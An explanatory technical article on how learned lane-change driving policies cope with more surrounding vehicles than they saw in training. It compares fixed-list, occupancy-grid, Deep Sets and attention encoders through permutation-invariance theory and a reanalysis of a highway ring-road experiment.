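# How learned driving policies cope with traffic they were not trained on, and how network architecture affects it

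## What it means for a driving policy to meet unseen traffic

A driving policy is a learned function that turns what a vehicle observes into a driving action, such as a change of lane. Many researchers train such policies in simulated traffic by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The training traffic includes only a sample of the possible numbers and arrangements of cars, with a few kinds of driver on a few roads. The policy then has to drive in traffic outside that sample. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer when the policy does it without further training.

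Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, give a small example of unseen traffic. Their policy decides when a car on a simulated three-lane highway should change lanes. The highway is a 1,000 m ring, and the car under the policy's control (the ego vehicle) has sensors that reach 80 m ahead and 80 m behind. One of their two training sets contained only moments with at most six other vehicles. They then tested the policy on the ring with 30 to 90 vehicles. With 90 vehicles, about fourteen are typically within the 160 m that the sensors cover, more than twice the maximum in that training set. The driving goal is unchanged, but the network has to make a sensible decision from a description of fourteen cars after learning only from descriptions of six or fewer.

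### How a policy learns to drive

Reinforcement learning treats driving as a series of steps. At each step the vehicle is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and ends up in a new state. For Huegle and colleagues the state consists of the ego vehicle's speed, whether there is a lane to its left and right, and the relative distance, speed and lane of each car in range. There are three actions: keep the lane, move left, move right. The reward is

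$$r = 1 - c - \frac{|v - v^{*}|}{v^{*}}$$

Here $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $v^{*}$ is its target speed, and $c$ is a penalty of 0.01 for choosing a lane change, or 0 for staying in lane. A car with a target speed of 24 m/s that is stuck at 18 m/s behind a slow driver receives a reward of 0.75 per step. If a lane change frees it, the penalty applies once and the reward then rises to nearly 1 per step. The formula has no penalty for collisions, because a separate safety module keeps the distance to the car ahead and overrides unsafe lane changes. Scores from this experiment therefore measure how closely the car keeps to its target speed, not how safely it drives.

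The policy should maximise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step into the future so that later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from a state if the vehicle follows the policy. The Q-function gives the expected return if the vehicle first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy.

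Q-learning estimates the Q-function of the best possible policy. Each recorded step supplies a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and a next state *s′*, and the algorithm moves its estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*) toward *r* plus γ times the highest Q-value available in *s′*. The finished policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network computes the estimates. The recorded steps can come from any driver, so Huegle and colleagues were able to collect theirs, half a million per training set, with a program that changed lanes at random whenever it could. For the same reason, they could cap the traffic at six cars just by choosing which records to train on.

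Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed a loop that runs the current policy for a while, uses a value function to estimate whether each action was better or worse than expected, and makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. Large changes can ruin a policy, so PPO uses clipping to remove the incentive to make them. At the setting that worked best in the paper's tests, the algorithm gains nothing by raising a good action's probability above 1.2 times its old value or lowering a bad action's below 0.8 times. PPO needs fresh data from the current policy after every round of updates. Huegle and colleagues tried PPO with their network but returned to Q-learning because PPO needed more training and was harder to apply to driving.

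### Simulators and closed-loop tests

Nobody can safely collect this much experience on real roads, so researchers use simulators. In each simulator, a traffic agent (a model of a driver) controls the surrounding vehicles. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. In self-play, copies of the policy drive the other cars. Six simulators recur in the studies on this subject. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys the first five in the table.

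| Simulator | What it offers | What moves the other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Open-source simulation of traffic flow on road networks | Rule-based car-following models |
| highway-env | Small, fast highway and intersection scenes for trying out algorithms | IDM with a lane-change rule |
| CARLA | Photorealistic 3D streets with simulated camera images | A rule-based autopilot |
| nuPlan | A planning benchmark from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities | Recordings, IDM or a learned model |
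| Waymax | Scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, many at once on graphics chips | Recordings, IDM or a learned model |
| PufferDrive | Waymo scenes in a plain 2D view, at very high speed | Usually copies of the policy |

Simulators can gain speed by leaving out detail. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) points out that CARLA's realism makes it slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. PufferDrive instead reduces the world to objects such as vehicles and lanes. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 300,000 training steps per second on a single graphics chip. Nocturne, an earlier simulator, ran at about 2,000.

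Most of the relevant tests are closed-loop, meaning that the policy drives in a simulated world and its actions affect what it observes next. An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a recording. Rahmani and colleagues cite growing evidence that open-loop accuracy correlates poorly with closed-loop quality. One reason is that errors accumulate in a closed loop. A policy that steers slightly too far left at every step will leave the lane, but it looks nearly perfect in an open-loop test because each step starts from the recorded position.

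In log replay, the surrounding vehicles repeat the recorded movements of real vehicles and do not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and can hit it. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) partly allows for this by counting only collisions that the ego vehicle causes, so a hit from behind does not count unless the ego vehicle was changing lanes. Log replay does preserve real human speeds and gaps. Cars in IDM traffic brake for the ego vehicle, but they all follow the same predictable rule.

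### Four kinds of change

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that zero-shot transfer is a class of problems rather than a single one, and that a method that improves transfer in some settings could harm it in others. In their block-stacking example, stacking blocks in new configurations and stacking more blocks than before are different abilities. Similarly, a driving policy can meet vehicles in new arrangements or in greater numbers than in training, and the drivers and roads can also change.

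The number of vehicles in range can change, for example from six to fourteen, as traffic density (the number of vehicles per length of road) changes. The configuration, meaning the vehicles' positions, lanes and speeds, can change even when the number doesn't. For example, six cars might be spread out along the right lane instead of surrounding the ego vehicle. Tests on held-out recordings mostly measure how a policy handles new configurations. In *Comfort by Construction* (2026), for example, policies train on 80,000 Waymo scenarios in PufferDrive and are tested on 10,000 others. The configurations and many of the streets are new, but the policy controls every vehicle in the scene, so the drivers are the same as in training.

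Drivers can behave differently in scenes that look identical. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, trained one policy to cross an intersection where the ego vehicle had priority, and another where it did not. When they started both policies from the same initial state, the one trained with priority drove more aggressively, since other cars had always given way to it, and the one trained without priority yielded. Each policy had learned how the drivers around it behave, which a snapshot of positions and speeds does not show.

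Huegle and colleagues trained policies on the three-lane ring and tested them on five lanes. Another car can then be up to four lanes away instead of at most two, so the input number for this distance takes values that never occurred in training.

A policy's success with one kind of change is weak evidence that it will handle the others. Distelzweig and colleagues trained PPO policies by self-play and evaluated them in 1,000 held-out interactive scenes from Waymo's validation data, varying only the agent that controlled the other traffic. The policies with the simpler reward caused almost no collisions in these scenes when self-play policies also controlled the traffic. Their collision rate was an order of magnitude higher in IDM traffic, and a hundred billion steps of training did not close the gap.

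Few tests change only one thing, though. Going from 30 to 90 cars on the three-lane ring also changes the configuration, because the average spacing within a lane falls from 100 m to 33 m, which leaves less room to overtake. A policy may therefore score lower in dense traffic only because dense traffic is slow. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the difference between performance in the test and in training, and they caution that it is misleading when the test is inherently easier or harder. The gap is also zero for a policy that performs equally badly in both. It is fairer to compare the policy with one that trained on denser traffic and faces the same test. The second training set of Huegle and colleagues makes this possible because it has no cap on the number of vehicles.

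### One scene in three formats

How a network copes with fourteen cars depends in part on how it receives them. Take a smaller scene, with the ego vehicle in the middle lane and four cars around it:

| Car | Distance ahead (m) | Relative speed (m/s) | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −4 | same |
| B | −15 | +5 | left |
| C | 30 | +2 | left |
| D | 45 | 0 | right |

A fixed-list input has a set number of slots, filled with cars usually sorted by distance. With six slots, the scene becomes (1, 12, −4, 0), (1, −15, 5, −1), (1, 30, 2, −1), (1, 45, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0). Zeros fill the empty slots, and the first number in each slot is a presence flag that distinguishes a car at zero offset from no car. *Observations*, part of the Farama Foundation's highway-env documentation, describes this layout.

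A list with only three slots would leave out car D, and one with six slots would leave out eight of fourteen cars. A longer list has a different problem, because an ordinary fully connected network has separate weights for each slot. If training never puts more than six cars in range, the seventh slot of a sorted list always holds zeros, so training doesn't change the weights attached to it. When a seventh car appears, the network processes it with weights that still have their random starting values.

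Huegle and colleagues arranged their slots by lane instead, with two cars ahead and two behind in each of five lanes. The ring has only three lanes, so these slots could hold at most twelve cars, and at least two of the fourteen would still be left out.

The policy is also sensitive to the order in which its input lists the cars. If car B closes from 15 m to 11 m behind, it becomes the nearest car and swaps slots with car A. Six input numbers jump at once, although the traffic has hardly moved. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem permutation sensitivity and uses dimension sensitivity for the problem with the number of cars.

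An occupancy grid divides the area around the ego vehicle into cells and marks the ones that contain a car. A sample configuration in the Farama Foundation documentation uses 5 m cells and extends 27.5 m in each direction, which makes 121 cells. Cars A and B each occupy one cell, the other 119 are empty, and C and D are outside the grid. If each cell records only presence and relative speed, a car 8 m ahead produces the same input as a car 12 m ahead at the same relative speed. Losing that difference in distance is serious when the policy must decide whether to brake.

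Finer cells or a wider map require more computation. Leurent and Mercat used 2 m cells and needed 1,024 of them to cover 32 m in each direction. Huegle and colleagues doubled the length of their grid and got worse driving after the same amount of training. But with a grid, the order in which cars are listed doesn't matter, because a car's place in the input depends only on where the car is.

The third format is a set containing the vectors for A, B, C and D, with no slots and no filler. A set encoder processes every vector with the same weights and combines the results into one summary of fixed size. Deep Sets pools the vectors, for instance by adding them up, while an attention encoder first weights each car by its learned relevance. The encoder can take in a seventh car without special difficulty, because it processes that car with the same weights that training has adjusted on all the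 others.

Sets also have drawbacks. Each car's vector must include the information that a slot or cell would convey by its position, which is why Huegle and colleagues added the relative lane for the set input. The summary is the same size for fourteen cars as for four, so it may lose detail. In practice, the number of cars is often still capped. For example, the PufferDrive policies of Distelzweig and colleagues receive only the 31 nearest vehicles.

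Grids and sets share a property called permutation invariance. Write $s_0$ for the state of the ego vehicle and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ for the states of the others. In the definition that Leurent and Mercat give, a policy π is permutation invariant if

$$\pi(a \mid s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N) = \pi(a \mid s_0, s_{\tau(1)}, \dots, s_{\tau(N)})$$

for every action *a* and every reordering τ of the *N* surrounding vehicles. The policy gives each action the same probability whichever car comes first in the list. Six cars allow 720 orderings and fourteen allow about 87 billion, and a network without the property would have to learn from examples that all of them describe one scene. Sorting by distance removes most of that burden, since a scene then has a single listing, but the jumps remain whenever two cars swap ranks. A network that is invariant by construction has what the field calls an inductive bias: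 its design excludes solutions that depend on order before it has processed any data.

However, the formula keeps *N* fixed because both sides describe the same cars. A policy can therefore satisfy it exactly with six cars and with fourteen, and still drive badly among fourteen.

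## What theory says about networks that ignore the order of vehicles

Theorists have worked out what a permutation-invariant network can compute and how much training data the invariance saves. These results don't show whether the network will cope with more cars than there were in training, and simple arithmetic shows how it can fail.

### The Deep Sets form

Deep Sets, the simplest kind of set encoder, computes

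$$\text{output} = \rho\left(\sum_{x \in X} \phi(x)\right)$$

Here $X$ is the set of surrounding cars and $x$ is the vector that describes one of them. The network φ uses the same weights to turn each car's vector into an embedding, a list of $L$ numbers. The encoder adds the embeddings component by component to get one list of $L$ numbers for the whole scene, which a second network ρ turns into the output. A sum is the same in any order, so the encoder is invariant whatever φ and ρ compute. In the driving policy of Huegle and colleagues, further layers combine the output with the ego vehicle's own speed and lane data to compute the Q-values.

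Suppose φ has two outputs. The first is 1 for every car, and the second is 1 only for a car less than 20 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. In the earlier scene with cars A to D, only car A meets this condition, so the outputs sum to (4, 1). ρ can then make a lane change more likely whenever the second number is at least 1. Learned embeddings are rarely this easy to interpret, but they work in the same way.

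Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that if a set's elements come from a countable universe, one whose elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a function of the set is permutation invariant if and only if it can be written in this form for some φ and ρ. For continuous quantities such as distance, they proved this only for sets of a fixed size, but conjectured that it holds in general. For the continuous case, the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) states that the form can approximate any continuous invariant function on sets of a fixed size arbitrarily closely.

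In the proof for the countable case, every possible car has a number, and φ turns car number $c$ into $4^{-c}$. Cars 1 and 3 then add up to 0.265625, which is 0.101 in base 4. The positions of the ones show which cars are present, so a single number encodes the whole set. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, objected that no neural network can compute this φ, because it jumps between neighbouring inputs and networks with the usual activation functions compute only continuous functions. Precision is also a problem, since car number 1,000 would change the sum by $4^{-1000}$.

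The proof for continuous quantities uses powers instead. For two cars at 12 m and 30 m, φ turns each distance $x$ into $(x, x^2)$, and the sum is (42, 1044). Only one pair of distances gives those two totals, so ρ can recover both distances and compute anything that depends on them. Three cars need a third power, and each further car needs one more, so the embedding in this construction has to grow with the number of cars.

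### How much data invariance saves

Six cars can be ordered in 720 ways, and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion. These counts overstate the practical saving from ignoring order, because a network can learn that order is irrelevant without seeing every ordering. Several theorems measure the saving more carefully.

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated it exactly for linear regression. The input has $d$ numbers, which could be one number for each of $d$ cars, and the true relationship is linear and invariant, with some random noise. They compared an ordinary least-squares fit with the same fit averaged over all orderings. With $n$ training examples, where $n$ is greater than $d + 1$, averaging lowers the expected test error by

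$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\dim A$ is the number of independent ways in which a linear model can violate the invariance. An invariant linear model must give every car the same weight, so it has one free weight instead of $d$, and $\dim A$ is $d - 1$. For 15 cars and 30 examples, the benefit equals the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, it is 1.4% of that variance. The benefit is always positive, but in this setting it is close to zero when data are plentiful.

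In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) studied kernel regression, which can fit complicated functions by comparing each new input with the training examples. Their invariant version averages the comparison over all reorderings of the input. Its error bound matches that of the ordinary method with a larger sample. The factor by which the sample is effectively multiplied approaches the number of reorderings, which is 720 for six numbers. It gets close to that limit only with very large samples, and can do so slowly when the input has many dimensions. If the target function is rough, the error still falls very slowly as data accumulate, with or without invariance. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) proves that the error also falls at a faster rate for continuous groups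 of transformations, such as rotations. Reorderings of cars form a finite group, so only the gain in effective sample size applies to them.

These results rest on assumptions that driving does not meet. Elesedy and Zaidi assume normally distributed inputs for their formula, while Bietti and colleagues assume inputs spread evenly over a sphere. In both analyses the target is exactly invariant, the training examples are independent, and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A reinforcement-learning policy collects its data in sequences, so its examples are not independent. More importantly for transfer, $d$ is fixed. The theorems compare two models trained and tested on the same number of cars, so they do not cover a model trained on six cars and tested on fifteen.

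### Why more cars can still cause errors

Invariance to the order of cars does not guarantee that a policy will work with more cars than it was trained on. For example, a Deep Sets policy might drive perfectly among up to six cars. If one component of φ is 1 for every car, the sum includes the number of cars. It is then possible to change ρ so that the policy makes the same decisions as before for six cars or fewer and the opposite decisions for seven or more. Both policies are exactly invariant, and no amount of data with at most six cars can distinguish them. Which one training produces depends on the pooling, the rest of the network and the training algorithm.

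Sum pooling has the most obvious problem. Suppose that each car adds about 0.5 to some component of the total. Training with one to six cars then gives sums between 0.5 and 3, while twelve cars give a sum of 6. That value never occurred in training, so the training data don't determine ρ's output for it.

The output can still be right if the task has a suitable form. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up sets of at most ten digits and tested them on sets of up to 100 digits, or up to 50 when the digits were handwritten images. Deep Sets did much better on the long sets than two kinds of recurrent network, which read the digits one after another. For this task, φ only has to output the value of each digit and ρ only has to return the sum unchanged, so the correct rule is a straight line that continues beyond the training range. Errors still accumulated with the images. If a network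 misreads 1% of digits, it makes at least one mistake in about 10% of sets of ten and 40% of sets of fifty, and the observed accuracy closely matched that calculation. A lane-change decision involves thresholds, such as whether a gap is long enough, so it is not a straight-line function of the traffic, and success at adding digits is weak evidence about driving.

Mean pooling keeps the values in range. If each car contributes 0.5, the mean is 0.5 for six cars and for twelve. But the mean doesn't preserve the number of cars, so duplicating every car in a scene leaves it unchanged. It can also take values that fall between those from training. Suppose φ gives 1 for a car that is braking hard and 0 for any other. In training with up to six cars, the smallest mean above zero is 1/6, or about 0.17. One braking car among twelve gives 0.08. ρ then has to treat 0.08 as an emergency, although the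 nearest values from training are 0 (no danger) and 0.17 (one car in six braking hard).

Han, Chen and Li (2026), in *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics*, use a Deep Sets encoder to describe physical systems with varying numbers of particles. To handle the changing size, they predict only quantities that do not grow with the system, such as average energy. A driving policy can't be limited in that way, because it needs counts, such as the number of cars to overtake before an exit, as well as averages, such as the speed of the surrounding traffic.

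Max pooling takes the largest value of each component across the vehicles' embeddings. It works well when the answer depends on a single car, such as the distance to the nearest one, and adding ordinary cars doesn't change the answer. It also ignores duplicates. If φ gives two slow trucks side by side the same embedding, the maximum is the same as for one truck, even though only the pair blocks both lanes. To avoid this, φ would have to represent the lanes in separate components.

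Attention might seem to avoid these problems, since it picks out the relevant cars. In the attention-based network that Huegle and colleagues used as a comparison, car $j$ receives a score $e_j$ and then a weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_m \exp(e_m)}$$

The encoder multiplies each car's vector by its weight and adds up the results. The weights always sum to 1, so this is a weighted mean, and like an ordinary mean it does not show how many cars there are. Suppose a scene has six cars, and one critical car has a score of 3 while the other five have a score of 0. Since $\exp(3)$ is about 20.1 and $\exp(0)$ is 1, the critical car has a weight of 20.1/25.1, or 0.80. The table continues the calculation for larger scenes and compares it with the other examples.

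| Cars in range | Sum, if each car adds 0.5 | Mean of the same values | Attention weight of the critical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Among 30 cars, more than half of the result comes from irrelevant cars. The critical car's score would have to rise from 3 to about 4.8 to restore its weight to 0.80, but a score that depends only on that car and the ego vehicle does not change when others arrive. A larger difference in scores reduces the dilution. With a difference of 5 instead of 3, the weight falls only from 0.97 among six cars to 0.84 among 30. Training on small scenes does little to produce this larger difference, because a weight of 0.80 may already be enough for good decisions there.

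### How long the embedding has to be

A network may also fail because its embedding is too small to describe the larger scene. Wagstaff and colleagues proved in 2019 that if each element is a single number and φ and ρ are continuous, the embedding needs at least as many components as the largest set has elements in order to represent every continuous invariant function. An embedding of that length is also sufficient for sets of that size and all smaller ones. In principle, one network with a fourteen-component embedding could therefore handle any scene with one to fourteen cars, if each car is described by a single number.

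The proof uses the maximum of a set of $M$ independent numbers. If ρ could always recover the maximum from a sum, then subtracting the largest element's contribution and applying ρ again would give the next largest, and repeating this would recover the entire set. The sum would therefore have to determine all $M$ numbers, but no continuous function can map $M$ dimensions into fewer without sending some distinct points to the same point.

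A driving policy can work with approximate answers, but *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) shows that a shorter embedding cannot even come close for some functions. Its example sorts numbers from largest to smallest, then alternately adds and subtracts them. If the numbers are the positions of four cars in one lane, the result is the gap between the first two cars plus the gap between the last two, apart from a constant. With three components instead of four, the worst-case error is at least as large as that of a constant guess. The example is plausible for driving because a lane-changing policy has to judge gaps between cars.

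The maximum, on the other hand, is easy to approximate. A single component is enough if φ computes $e^{ax}$ and ρ computes $\log(\cdot)/a$ for some large number $a$. The result is never below the true maximum and is at most $\log(M)/a$ above it for a set of $M$ elements. If $x$ measures how threatening each car is on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ is 10, the overestimate can reach 0.18 with six cars and 0.34 with thirty. It is largest when all the cars are equally threatening, as they might be in a traffic jam. The same φ and ρ become less accurate as the set grows, even though the function they approximate has not changed.

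In practice, networks often need a shorter embedding than the theoretical minimum. Wagstaff and colleagues (2019) trained networks to predict the median of sets of various sizes, using embeddings of various lengths. Lengthening the embedding reduced the error only up to a critical length, which rose roughly in proportion to the set size but stayed below it. The networks had learned to estimate the median from the typical distribution of the inputs rather than compute it exactly. This shortcut allows a shorter embedding, but it may stop working when the distribution changes.

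The theory is less precise when each car is described by several numbers instead of one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features*, proved that the necessary embedding length grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of elements $N$ and the number of features $D$. For one type of φ, at most $N^4D^2$ components are enough. With fourteen cars and three features each, that is 345,744. An older construction, which only approximates the target, gives 679 for the same case. As for a lower bound, fourteen cars with three features have 42 independent numbers, and one of the designs that Wang and colleagues analysed needs at least 56 components. These bounds leave open whether an embedding of, say, 100 numbers is always enough for fourteen cars. They also concern only whether a suitable φ and ρ exist. Wang and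 colleagues note that ρ may have to be very complex, and there is no particular reason why training on six cars would produce the right one.

### Looking at several cars at once

In Deep Sets, φ processes one car at a time. The gap between two other cars depends on both of them, so ρ must compute it from the sum. Wagstaff and colleagues describe a wider family of designs, called Janossy pooling, in which φ takes several elements at once and the encoder sums the results over every ordered selection of them. If φ takes two cars at a time, it can compute the gap between them directly. Self-attention, which compares every element with every other, is closely related to this design.

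Processing pairs of cars takes more computation, since six cars form 30 ordered pairs and fourteen form 182. If the encoder uses a plain sum, pairs also make the problem of range worse, because going from six to twelve cars multiplies the number of terms by 4.4, compared with doubling it in Deep Sets.

### Sorting, shuffling and fixed-size encodings

Sorting the cars before the network reads them also gives exact invariance. Wagstaff and colleagues note that a sufficiently large network can approximate any continuous invariant function from a sorted list, and the alternating sum that a short embedding cannot represent is easy to compute once the numbers are sorted. But the choice of order matters. Finding the largest of several integers is easy if they are listed in numerical order and harder if they are listed alphabetically by their English names. In driving, sorting by distance is a natural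 choice for avoiding the nearest car, but it mixes the lanes, so the car directly ahead can appear in any slot.

*Fixed-Dimensional and Permutation Invariant State Representation of Autonomous Driving* (Duan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes more precisely the jump that occurs when two cars swap places. Suppose two cars have the vectors $(j, 2)$ and $(1, 5)$ and are sorted by their first number. While $j$ is just below 1, the input is close to (1, 2, 1, 5). Once $j$ passes 1, it becomes close to (1, 5, 1, 2). A network can learn to give the same output on both sides of the swap, but it has to learn this from data for every pair of slots. The jump occurs because each car's other features move along with the one that determines the order. If each car had only its first number, the input would stay close to (1, 1) throughout.

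A third option is to shuffle the list at random during training, so that the network learns to disregard the order, though only approximately. Averaging the policy's outputs over several random orderings at run time reduces the remaining dependence on order. With four orderings, the variance that comes from the ordering falls to about a quarter. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, a 2019 paper on training with transformed copies of the data, proves that such training does not raise the complexity term in its error bound if the data are exactly invariant, and that an extra bias term appears if they are only approximately invariant. The labels given to surrounding cars are arbitrary, so the exact case applies as long as the description of the scene does not depend on those labels.

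Shuffling can also help with the untrained slots in a long list. If a list has fourteen slots and the shuffle includes the empty ones, six cars will eventually appear in all fourteen, and training will adjust the weights of every slot. The network still never receives more than six cars at once, so larger totals remain unfamiliar.

Duan and colleagues proposed a fixed-size encoding called encoding sum and concatenation. It encodes each car with a network, adds up the results, and appends the data on the ego vehicle and the road. A policy network then processes the combined vector. This is the Deep Sets design with the policy network as ρ. Duan and colleagues compared the encoding with a sorted list and an unsorted list on six artificial functions, built from operations such as minimum, maximum and mean. Each input had up to 20 elements with five features each, and each training set had a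 million examples. On average, the encoding's error was 62.2% lower than the sorted list's, which was 20.7% lower than the unsorted list's.

The encoding's advantage over the sorted list varied widely between functions. On the first function with 20 elements, the error was 5.0 for the encoding and 9.0 for the sorted list. On the sixth, it was 62 for the encoding and 508 for the sorted list. A single network trained on sets of one to 20 elements did about as well as networks trained for one size, which suggests that training on varied set sizes need not reduce accuracy. But all the test sizes were within the training range, the networks learned from correct answers instead of by reinforcement, and none of the tasks involved driving.

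Duan and colleagues also give a proof that their encoding can distinguish any two scenes if it has more components than the total number of features across all cars, but the proof has a gap. It applies the sums of powers to each feature separately, and Wang and colleagues show that this discards the information about which features belong together. Suppose one car is 12 m ahead and closing at 4 m/s, while another is 30 m ahead and pulling away at 2 m/s. If the two cars swap speeds, every sum of powers stays the same because the scene still contains the same distances and the same speeds. Yet only the first scene calls for prompt braking, since in the second the near car is pulling away. The method may still distinguish such scenes, because a trained φ can combine a car's distance and speed before the addition.

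### Keeping only the nearest cars

Many policies avoid large sets by keeping only the nearest $N$ cars, which also limits the range of the pooled values. With $N = 6$, if each car adds 0.5 to a pooled component, that component never exceeds 3, however dense the traffic is. Attention is also never diluted across more than six cars.

Cars left out of the input can matter, though. Huegle and colleagues describe a scene in which the best lane depends on the third and fourth nearest cars, so knowing only the two nearest is not enough to choose it. Similarly, if the input covers only one lane on each side, a car two lanes to the right cannot influence the decision. Huegle and colleagues filled empty slots with imaginary cars rather than zeros. These cars are at the edge of the sensor range and travel at the ego vehicle's speed, so they should not affect the decision.

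A fixed number of nearest cars also covers less road as traffic gets denser. With 30 cars on the three-lane ring, the six nearest would extend about 100 m in each direction on average. The sensors reach only 80 m, so the policy usually receives every car in range. With 90 cars, the six nearest are all within about 33 m. A car 50 m behind in the left lane, driving 10 m/s faster than the ego vehicle, would then be missing from the input when the policy decides whether to move left, even though it would arrive in five seconds.

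## Tests with more vehicles than in training

The claim that set encoders cope better with heavier traffic comes from a lane-change experiment by Huegle and colleagues at the University of Freiburg and BMW. They trained four kinds of network on scenes with at most six cars in sensor range, then tested them on a ring road with up to 90 cars. The Deep Sets policy, DeepSet-Q, scored highest at every density they tabulated, and they concluded that Deep Sets generalise better to unseen situations than the alternatives. Their results support that conclusion for light and moderate traffic. In the heaviest traffic, though, the restricted training reduced the performance of the Deep Sets policy about as much as that of a policy with a fixed-list input.

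### The lane-change experiment

Both training sets came from a simulated ring with 30 to 60 cars. The restricted set has at most six cars in range and keeps the proportions of the original traffic up to that limit. It is as large as the unrestricted set, so the restricted policies learned from the same amount of data but from emptier scenes.

If the cars are evenly spread, 16% of them are within the sensors' range, which is about 5 of 30, 10 of 60 or 14 of 90. The number varies from moment to moment. If the cars took independent random positions, six or fewer would be in range about 83% of the time with 30 cars, 15% with 60 and less than 1% with 90. Averaged over the tested densities, the probability is roughly a quarter. Huegle and colleagues plotted the counts from their own simulations and also noted that the restricted set covers only a small fraction of the possible situations.

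Even restricted training therefore covers most of the 30-car test, but it covers almost none of the 90-car test. Unrestricted training does not fully cover the 90-car test either, because fourteen or more cars would be in range only about 8% of the time on a 60-car ring, and much less often on rings with fewer cars.

The four networks differ in how they process data on the surrounding cars. One uses the fixed list with slots for each lane. Another uses an occupancy grid of 80 by 5 cells with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the grid. The third is Deep Sets with sum pooling, and the fourth, Set2Set-Q, uses attention. The team tried 20 random configurations of the input layers for each design. They tuned the final layers only for the fixed list and reused them in the other networks, which if anything favours the fixed list.

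In the Deep Sets network, φ turns the three numbers that describe each car into a vector of 80 numbers, and ρ reduces the sum of these vectors to 20 numbers. Fourteen cars are described by 42 numbers, so a sum with 80 components isn't obviously too short to describe the scene. If the network fails with fourteen cars, the cause is more likely what it learned than the length of its embedding.

The team trained each network ten times and tested every policy at densities from 30 to 90 cars, in steps of five. Each density had 20 scenarios with different starting positions and drivers. The other drivers' top speeds ranged from 7 to 29 m/s, and the ego vehicle's target speed was 24 m/s, so it often had slower cars to overtake. The tables give the mean score and standard deviation over the ten training runs. A higher score means the ego vehicle kept closer to its target speed.

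Scores after unrestricted training:

| Network | 30 cars | 50 cars | 70 cars | 90 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 215.5 ± 1.6 | 177.0 ± 2.4 | 143.9 ± 3.5 | 126.7 ± 4.1 |
| Grid (CNN) | 203.2 ± 4.2 | 164.5 ± 3.2 | 136.4 ± 2.2 | 123.9 ± 1.7 |
| Fixed list | 201.6 ± 7.2 | 163.2 ± 8.2 | 134.5 ± 5.5 | 121.2 ± 4.8 |
| Set2Set | 165.0 ± 27.2 | 134.2 ± 20.6 | 115.4 ± 11.2 | 110.0 ± 8.9 |

Scores after training with at most six cars in range:

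| Network | 30 cars | 50 cars | 70 cars | 90 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 213.9 ± 2.0 | 171.5 ± 7.2 | 136.1 ± 6.0 | 117.1 ± 6.7 |
| Fixed list | 187.3 ± 10.3 | 148.3 ± 8.0 | 120.8 ± 6.6 | 113.4 ± 5.4 |
| Grid (CNN) | 179.6 ± 19.2 | 141.2 ± 13.9 | 116.9 ± 9.6 | 106.6 ± 5.4 |
| Set2Set | 150.1 ± 21.6 | 122.1 ± 16.6 | 108.6 ± 9.4 | 103.6 ± 6.2 |

### What the restricted training cost

The next table shows how much each network's score falls, at the same density, when its training includes only the emptier scenes:

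| Network | 30 cars | 50 cars | 70 cars | 90 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 0.7% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed list | 7.1% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Grid (CNN) | 11.6% | 14.2% | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| Set2Set | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |

The loss for Deep Sets grows steadily with the number of cars, from almost nothing to 7.6% at 90 cars. That is slightly more than the fixed list's 6.4%, but the difference is well within the variation between training runs. Deep Sets still scores 3.7 points higher at 90 cars, but the standard error of that lead is about 2.7 points, so another ten runs could plausibly reverse it. At 30 cars, the lead is 26.7 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

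Deep Sets has its clearest advantage in the test most similar to the restricted training. With 30 cars on the ring, six cars or fewer would be in range about four-fifths of the time, yet the fixed list and the grid lost 7% and 12%. Larger numbers of cars therefore can't fully explain those losses. Perhaps these networks need more varied examples to learn the same behaviour even in sparse traffic. The variation between training runs also suggests this for the grid, whose standard deviation at 30 cars rose from 4 to 19 points.

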